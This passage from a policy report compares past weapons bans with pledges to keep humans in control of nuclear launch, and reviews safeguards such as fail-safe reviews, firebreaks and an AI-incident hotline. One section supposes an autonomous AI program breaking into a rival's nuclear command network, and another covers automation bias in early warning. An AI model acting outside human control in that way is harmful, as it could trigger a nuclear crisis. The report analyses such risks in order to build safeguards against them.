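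Part of the reason was that the weapons were nearly ready. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reported that about a dozen American laser weapon projects were active. The most advanced, the rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure System, was officially meant to jam enemy sights and sensors, but it could burn a retina from about a kilometre away. In spring 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, was offering a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, promising in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

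Norinco's leaflet helped the campaign, because governments could no longer regard the danger as remote. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 1 September the Defense Department reversed its position. Diplomats meeting in Vienna adopted the protocol on 13 October. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the same week, little more than a month after the army had ordered the first 20 for $12 million. The programme had been expected to cost $250 million. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product too.

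So a government gave up a weapon it had started to buy, and no nuclear power gave up as much for the launch pledge. Officials differed over how much they wanted the weapon, and the army's leadership found that it could do without its programme. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Commanders had been uneasy even before the ban. Prototypes of two earlier lasers went to the Gulf War, but nobody used them, and in Somalia General Anthony Zinni forbade his troops to use lasers to dazzle or flash-blind people.

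The final text also protected the lasers that armed forces did want. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in people using the naked eye or ordinary glasses, and forbids states to pass such weapons to anyone else. Lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs remain legal, even if they blind someone by accident, and so do lasers aimed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck noted that a laser pointed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them without damaging the binoculars. She argued that no fair reading of the protocol could excuse this use, but campaigners called the exception a serious loophole.

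Ten states in Vienna also wanted to ban production, but four refused, partly because a production ban would need inspections. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the protocol has no verification provision and does not prevent states from developing or stockpiling the weapons. Delegates left these gaps to later conferences, which have not filled them. Armies have since bought lasers that only dazzle, which the protocol allows, though Doswald-Beck warned that any laser able to dazzle at one distance will blind at a shorter one. No state has openly adopted a laser meant to blind people permanently.

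### Missile tests against satellites

The most recent case is a pledge rather than a treaty. In April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from Earth. The pledge covers only these tests, so the United States may still own such missiles, practise without hitting anything, and use them in a war.

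The United States gave up little that it needed when it pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Its navy had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite. Another test would have scattered debris through orbits where the United States has more satellites than any other country. A Chinese test in 2007 left more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, and a Russian one in November 2021 left about 1,500.

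By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the same promise, including the United States and every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states to do so, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Only four countries have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and the United States is the only one of them to have made the pledge. No country carried out another such test in the three years after the American announcement, but the three that had not made the pledge also refrained, so the pledge can't explain much of the restraint.

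### Bans that faced temptation

| Ban | What states renounced | How much anyone wanted it then | When it became attractive | Did stricter rules follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons, 1899 | Dropping explosives from the air, for five years | Hardly at all | Most great powers refused to renew the ban; bombing began in 1911 | No, only a general rule on undefended towns |
| Orbit, 1967 | Placing nuclear weapons in orbit | Little, though Moscow wanted a near substitute | Soviet partial-orbit missiles; suspected Russian weapon since 2024 | No; Russia vetoed a wider text in 2024 |
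| Seabed, 1971 | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | Hardly at all | It never clearly did | No, and none seemed necessary |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Developing, making and keeping them | The US had an arsenal but could spare it; Moscow wanted more | Secret Soviet programme for some two decades | No; inspection talks failed in 2001 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Using and transferring them | Some armies and companies did; Pentagon leaders saw no need | Manufacturers were ready to sell when the ban came | No; gaps on production and checking remain |
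| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Destructive missile tests | Little in the US; unclear in China, Russia and India | No such moment yet for those that promised | A UN resolution, but no treaty |

The Seabed Treaty held because nobody wanted the weapon it banned. The balloon ban held for the same reason during its five years, and the American promise on satellites appears to have as well. These cases are compatible with Royse's view that the rule itself had no effect.

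Only the bans on balloons, biological weapons and lasers were tested by states that clearly wanted the weapon. The air powers of 1907 declined to renew the balloon ban, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. The United States stopped buying a laser, and China apparently did the same. This is the one fairly good example of a ban overcoming temptation, although Lodal's remark suggests the temptation was modest. The ban on weapons in orbit is harder to classify, because Soviet engineers worked around its wording and it is still disputed whether Russia is now preparing to go further.

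How a government escapes a ban seems to depend on whether other countries can see what it is doing. Nobody can bomb a city from an airship unnoticed, so France and Germany declined to renew that ban rather than break it. The Americans could track Soviet missile tests, so Soviet designers built a missile that arguably complied. Germ weapons can be made unseen in closed buildings, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on them. Three examples can't establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a state that others will catch has good reason to look for a legal way out first.

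The record gives more support to the idea that an easy promise can lead to something firmer. The statements about orbit in 1962 and 1963 became a treaty in 1967, and Nixon's renunciation of 1969 became one in 1972. In both cases the United States and the Soviet Union backed the treaty while they still had little use for the weapon. By contrast, no nuclear power voted for resolution 80/23 on human control of launch, even though it was not binding. Promises became law fairly easily, but neither treaty led to inspections, and none of the six cases produced the kind of checking that might have caught the Soviet programme.

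### Why the six cases give no success rate

The success rate of these bans depends on which ones are counted. Members are not known to have openly violated five of the six, a rate of 83 per cent. If only the three bans that members had a clear temptation to break are counted, and the laser ban is the one success, the rate is 33 per cent.

A ban's score also depends on when it is scored. A scholar who scored the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 would have called it a success, because the anthrax leak had not happened and outsiders knew very little about Biopreparat. By 2040, one of the apparent successes in the table could look as bad as the Convention does now. Such errors mostly overstate success, because secret breaches hide a ban's failure and few working bans look broken.

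The six are also not a fair sample. They are well-known agreements that governments concluded, so failed proposals are missing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists many more bans and limits that it counts as successes, including those on chemical arms, landmines, cluster munitions and exploding bullets. Adding them would change the result again, but not always toward more successes. According to Royse, governments condemned the use of exploding bullets against soldiers in 1868, before any army had used them in war. The bullets proved useful against aircraft in the First World War, and the air warfare rules drafted at The Hague in 1923 allowed airmen to use them.

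Even a random sample of six bans would be too small to estimate the success rate well. If three of the six had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent. The cases are also not independent, because the same two superpowers negotiated the treaties on orbit, the seabed and biological weapons within about five years, for overlapping reasons. The cases can still show how such bans hold or fail, and which conditions accompany each outcome.

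### The nearest precedent

| Rule | Would outsiders notice a breach? | Is it law? | What does it restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch pledge | Probably not, unless the state announced it | No | A procedure |
| Balloons | Yes | Yes, between members | An act |
| Orbit | They would see the launch but perhaps not the warhead | Yes | Hardware in a place |
| Seabed | Possibly, by watching the work at sea | Yes | Hardware in a place |
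| Biological weapons | Perhaps not for years | Yes | Materials and equipment, judged by their purpose |
| Blinding lasers | They would notice use, but not a hidden stock | Yes | Use and transfer of hardware |
| Anti-satellite tests | Yes, within hours or days | No | An act |

The American promise on anti-satellite tests is the closest in form to the promises of human control over nuclear launch. In both cases, governments made separate statements about their own conduct, which their successors could withdraw. Neither promise requires a state to give up equipment, whether anti-satellite missiles or the computers and communication lines used for nuclear launch. Both also began with a government that had little use for what it was renouncing.

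The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests has 37 supporters, but three of the four countries that have carried out such a test have not joined. One of those three, China, has accepted human control of nuclear launch. However, violations of the anti-satellite pledge would be easier to detect, because a destructive test leaves a cloud of debris that several countries track with radar, while a change in launch software might leave no trace outside the building.

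That difference matters more than the legal form, because nobody can object to a breach they don't know about. The Biological Weapons Convention is therefore the better guide to how the launch pledge might fail, even though it is a treaty and deals with materials. An automated launch system could pass for decision support, much as a weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine plant. A government that wanted automation as a secret guarantee of retaliation could keep repeating its promise while breaking it, as the Soviet Union did under the convention. One that wanted to use automation as a threat would probably abandon the rule publicly, as the air powers did in 1907.

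## What has been done to turn the pledge into working safeguards

The promises about weapons in orbit became a treaty within five years, and Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons led to one in less than three. Britain made the first version of the launch pledge in June 2022, and more than four years later the pledge has led to one short section of American law and many proposals from outside government. Officials have held talks on AI and talks on nuclear weapons, but there is little public sign that they have worked out what human control of a launch requires.

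### American law and its gaps

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, which Joe Biden signed in December 2024, is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It covers the working of the weapons themselves, the checks that confirm an order comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The policy has no end date, although the act is annual.

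These safeguards come at the end of the chain from warning to launch. A system that transmitted the president's order and fired the missiles without crews would be contrary to the policy. But if software rated a warning as real and sent it straight to the president with no officer checking it, the president would still decide and the crews would still turn their keys, so the Pentagon could argue that it had complied. The Xi–Biden sentence of the month before wouldn't rule this out either. The executive branch's wording would, but it isn't law.

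Congress also used the word "should". It attached no penalty, withheld no money and asked for no report. An official who thought a new system violated the policy could object internally, but would have little basis for a legal challenge.

In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck had proposed a tougher bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the government from spending money to let an autonomous system launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, without "meaningful human control". Officials who knowingly violate such a ban risk their jobs and sometimes prosecution, which gives them a personal reason to ask what a system does before they pay for it.

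The bill would probably have stopped the automated system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019, in which software would match an attack to a response the president had approved in advance, because choosing the response means choosing the targets. A White House lawyer could still have argued that the earlier approval was meaningful human control, which is the kind of dispute Russia had in mind when it objected to that term. The bill had a Republican sponsor, Buck, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, a few weeks after the milder section 1638 had passed.

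The Biden administration set a stricter rule for itself. Its national security memorandum of October 2024 included an explicit prohibition, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This covers warnings that no human has checked, a gap that section 1638 leaves open. However, a president can withdraw such a framework without asking Congress.

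Other nuclear-armed states publish rules on who may order a launch, but these seldom deal with AI. France's defence code makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for carrying out the president's order. A 2010 Pakistani law puts the country's nuclear forces under a council that the prime minister chairs. Neither limits how much of the leader's information about an attack may come from software. Britain's 2022 strategy covers AI but isn't law. No nuclear-armed state besides the United States appears to have a statute on AI and nuclear launch, unless one counts North Korea's provision for an "automatic" strike, which would reduce human control.

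### Talks about AI and talks about nuclear weapons

In its July 2026 factsheet on the human-in-the-loop principle, the Arms Control Association found no active talks on putting the principle into practice. Kimball, who heads the association, repeated the complaint in September and added that nuclear-armed states had not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. Several meetings have taken place since.

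China and the United States have talked mostly about AI in general. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* quotes a Chinese spokesman confirming that Xi and Donald Trump had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and reports that little cooperation had followed the Xi–Biden statement until then. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

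*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that summit. The Chinese account affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". The American one announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange by November. Lonergan classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidents. They don't limit what either side may build and include no way to verify or enforce anything.

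Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their three-way declaration with Vladimir Putin. The declaration did not mention AI, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a fuller account of Trump's meeting with Xi on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If that accurately reports what Xi accepted, it is much broader than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. It would also be a real change for the United States, which had until then accepted such a limit only on nuclear launch.

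But Bessent was describing one of the main achievements of his own president's trip, so he had reason to present it favorably. He also spoke of humans being "involved", which is as vague here as it is in the Western pledge. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers have occasionally compared doctrines since 2010 in a forum called the "P5 process". They met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to anonymous diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). None of the five governments has described what they discussed. France, which chairs the group, had said in April that the year's topics should include measures to reduce strategic risks,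 a halt to producing material for bombs, the nuclear test ban treaty and strategic stability. AI isn't on that list, though it would fit easily under strategic risks.

Conditions were poor for any private exchange. On 8 October, at a public event at the UN, a senior American official accused China and Russia of secret nuclear tests, in a presentation that several diplomats called confrontational. Chinese and American officials have also met quietly in 2026, but those meetings were about the test allegations.

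The United States and China last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China declined to follow it up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington had already broken off its stability talks with Moscow over the invasion of Ukraine. So when Xi accepted human control in 2024, the talks in which officials might have asked what he meant had stopped.

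The Shenzhen declaration could reopen talks, since the three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters noted that they set no timetable or agenda. But the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's own statement omitted China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Still, as the association found in July, no two nuclear-armed states are publicly known to be working out what human control of a launch requires.

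### Looking for ways to fail

A government can do some of this work without negotiating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new fail-safe review. In these periodic reviews, independent experts examine a country's weapons and the systems around them for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a launch. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022.

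Isabelle Williams argues in the Initiative's article that AI undermines three assumptions behind older reviews: that a system would behave largely as its designers intended, that people would do the judging, and that engineers could test the technology adequately before relying on it. The first and third assumptions hold well for a coded lock, but not for a language model that gives different advice when someone reorders the options.

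She also wants reviewers to look beyond command and control. AI already helps with intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, all of which affect what a leader believes before any warning arrives. If an AI-written intelligence summary wrongly described an exercise as preparation for war, a president could be far more likely to believe a false warning the following week.

To see what a review might involve, imagine an early-warning centre that has bought software to rate possible launches. The reviewers could:

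- list every program whose output reaches a warning officer, including programs that the supplier updates remotely;
- feed the software recordings of past false alarms, such as sunlight on high clouds, and see how it rates them;
- plant errors during exercises and count how often officers overrule the software;
- switch it off without notice to find out whether the crew can still do the job.

The review would cost little by the standards of nuclear forces, though repairs might cost more. It would take perhaps a year or two of work by a panel with security clearances. Finding the right people could be harder than funding the work because, as Williams points out, those who build the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

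A review is much easier for a state to accept than an inspection because the state doesn't have to show its rivals anything, but other countries would have to take the results on trust. A government could publish the names of the panel members and the number of recommendations it had carried out, and still have ignored the most important one. A review also depends on people who are free to embarrass the government that hired them. Kirkpatrick's panel had the backing of an elected Congress, and it is hard to imagine a comparable group in Moscow or Pyongyang.

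### When software attacks the command system

In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts warned that a government may have only minutes to decide whether its rival ordered an attack if an AI system breaks into its nuclear command network, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts belong to a US–China dialogue whose work helps to inform official talks. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, presents an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses of AI in national security.

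The pledge doesn't help when autonomous AI causes a nuclear crisis without launching a weapon. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that experts want both countries' governments to draw a red line around nuclear systems, keep consequential cyberattacks under human control, and open a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

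The hotline is the easiest of these because it costs almost nothing and each side can test it every day. If an American program got loose in a Chinese network, Washington could call to admit it and explain how to shut the program down. But the caller might be lying, or the other side might not pick up, as when Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

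Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents nine days after the AsiaOne report. The experts weren't solely responsible, since American officials were proposing such a channel to China at about the same time.

A rule that a person must approve any serious cyberattack would limit attackers more, because a program that has to wait for approval may miss its chance. The rule would also be hard to enforce. The victim can often find traces of an intrusion, and sometimes work out which country it came from, but those traces would not show whether an officer had approved it.

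It is hard to define which systems the red line covers, because some satellites and communication lines carry both nuclear and ordinary military traffic. American and Chinese hackers would need to know which networks to stay out of, but a country that gave its rival a list would reveal where its launch orders travel. Without a list, an AI system exploring an air-defence network might cross the line by accident. Each side could instead promise to stay out of anything it has reason to believe serves nuclear forces. That promise would be safer to make than one based on a list, but a country that broke it could more easily excuse the breach.

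### Firebreaks and slower launch

Kimball proposes that the major nuclear-armed states formally commit, preferably in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also suggests technical talks on "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions inside a command system from leading to nuclear escalation.

One possible safeguard is to leave no electronic connection between the software that rates warnings and the computers that transmit launch orders. The software could display its rating, but a person would have to read it on one screen and type into another, a deliberately clumsy step. The missing connection would still be a barrier if the software did something nobody foresaw, whereas an instruction telling the software not to contact the launch computers might not be.

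The gap adds a few seconds and a chance of typing errors to systems that governments have spent heavily to make faster. Rivals couldn't see the gap, but engineers from both sides could compare designs in general terms without revealing where the equipment is.

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the Arms Control Association's November magazine, likewise argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A word close to "operational" caused trouble in UN resolution 80/23. In a warning centre, an operational safeguard might be a written rule that two named officers must agree on a warning, that each must look at data from a different sensor, and that either may stop the alarm without asking a superior.

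Kimball's most ambitious idea is that nuclear-armed states should move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would give them time to discover mistakes, as Podvig thinks Soviet procedure did in 1983.

The change would require the United States to give up its decades-old option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Commanders who rely on those missiles would object. A government with few submarines, or none that it trusts to survive, would have more reason to refuse. Outsiders could check some forms of the change, such as storing warheads away from missiles, but they couldn't confirm that a president had discarded a plan.

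Few governments have publicly responded to any of these proposals, so the objections in the table are mostly inferences from what governments would have to give up under each measure.

| Measure | Main cost | What a rival could check | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ban on paying for autonomous launch | Loss of a future option | The text of the law, and some budgets | Presidents who want a free hand |
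| Fail-safe review | Staff time and repairs | That a review took place | Governments that don't allow independent criticism |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Very little | Whether anyone answers | Hardly anyone |
| Human approval of major cyberattacks | Speed | The attack, but not who approved it | Cyber forces |
| Red line around nuclear systems | Access to useful networks | Some intrusions | Intelligence agencies |
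| Firebreaks in command systems | Seconds of delay | Almost nothing directly | Commanders who want a faster system |
| No prompt retaliation | The option to fire missiles before losing them | Some changes to forces, but not plans | States with vulnerable forces |

Governments tend to be able to accept the measures that demand the least of them soonest, and the hotline is the only measure in the table that Washington and Beijing have agreed on even in outline. Downs and his co-authors would expect this. The fail-safe review is a partial exception, because it could force a government to make expensive repairs but requires no trust between rivals.

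### The case for AI in command systems

American commanders already regard AI as useful to nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) criticizes this trend and quotes them. In October 2024, the head of US nuclear forces said that advanced AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026, the current commander said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's work because they help it interpret vast streams of data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all its services also includes nuclear command and control.

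The use of AI in nuclear operations may be less advanced than the commanders' enthusiasm suggests. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities as well as risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they concluded that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts could be right, since AI for nuclear operations may matter a great deal to one command without being a priority for the whole department.

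Their example of continuing progress is cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. Software that detects an intruder has to block the connection at once. If a person had to approve every block, the intruder might finish before the officer read the message. A rule requiring human approval of every automated action in NC3 would therefore make the networks easier to attack, and might bring about the crisis that the American and Chinese experts fear. It would make more sense here for people to oversee the software by setting its limits and reviewing what it blocks.

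Early warning is a harder case because AI could make it much better or much worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that warning officers mistake one false alarm in 100 for a real attack, while a new program mistakes one in 20. If an alarm goes to the leader only when both classify it as real, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one false alarm in 2,000 gets through. Adding the program makes a false warning twenty times less likely to reach the leader, even though the program is worse than the officers at recognizing false alarms.

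| Arrangement | False alarms that reach the leader |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 1 in 100 |
| Officers and software, both must agree | 1 in 2,000 |
| Software alone | 1 in 20 |
| Officers who accept whatever the software reports | 1 in 20 |

A ban on AI in early warning would give up the improvement shown in the second row. The Xi–Biden sentence would allow the system in the third row, which is five times worse than having no AI. The last row is an extreme case of automation bias. On paper it looks the same as the second row, and only an exercise with planted errors would reveal the difference.

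Requiring officers and software to agree before raising an alarm makes the system more likely to miss a real attack. If each misses one real attack in 50, a system that needs both will miss almost one in 25. A government that waits for explosions before it retaliates can accept that, but one that plans to launch on warning will want either the officers or the software to be able to raise the alarm alone, which gives up the protection against false alarms. The benefit of AI therefore depends partly on whether a government plans to launch on warning.

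Supporters of AI in NC3 also hope it will give leaders more time. If a president has ten minutes in all and software cuts the assessment of a warning from five minutes to two, eight minutes remain instead of five, and the extra three could be used to call Moscow. That time could also be lost if an enemy has faster missiles or if planners expect a faster answer because the assessment is faster. Kimball fears that AI will shorten the time for human judgement. The technology does not determine whether leaders will have more time or less, and a government that wanted its leader to have the extra minutes would have to reserve them in its procedures.

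Rules that allow useful applications of AI would have to be fairly detailed, which would make them harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains that inspectors enforcing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether software is supporting an officer or has replaced one.

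Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is less pessimistic. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would govern their use of AI for years. Because companies developed much of this technology, some of the standards and tests for it are already public. Two governments could therefore name a published test in an agreement and assure each other that their warning software had passed it, without describing the software. However, neither could be sure that the other was using the software that had passed.
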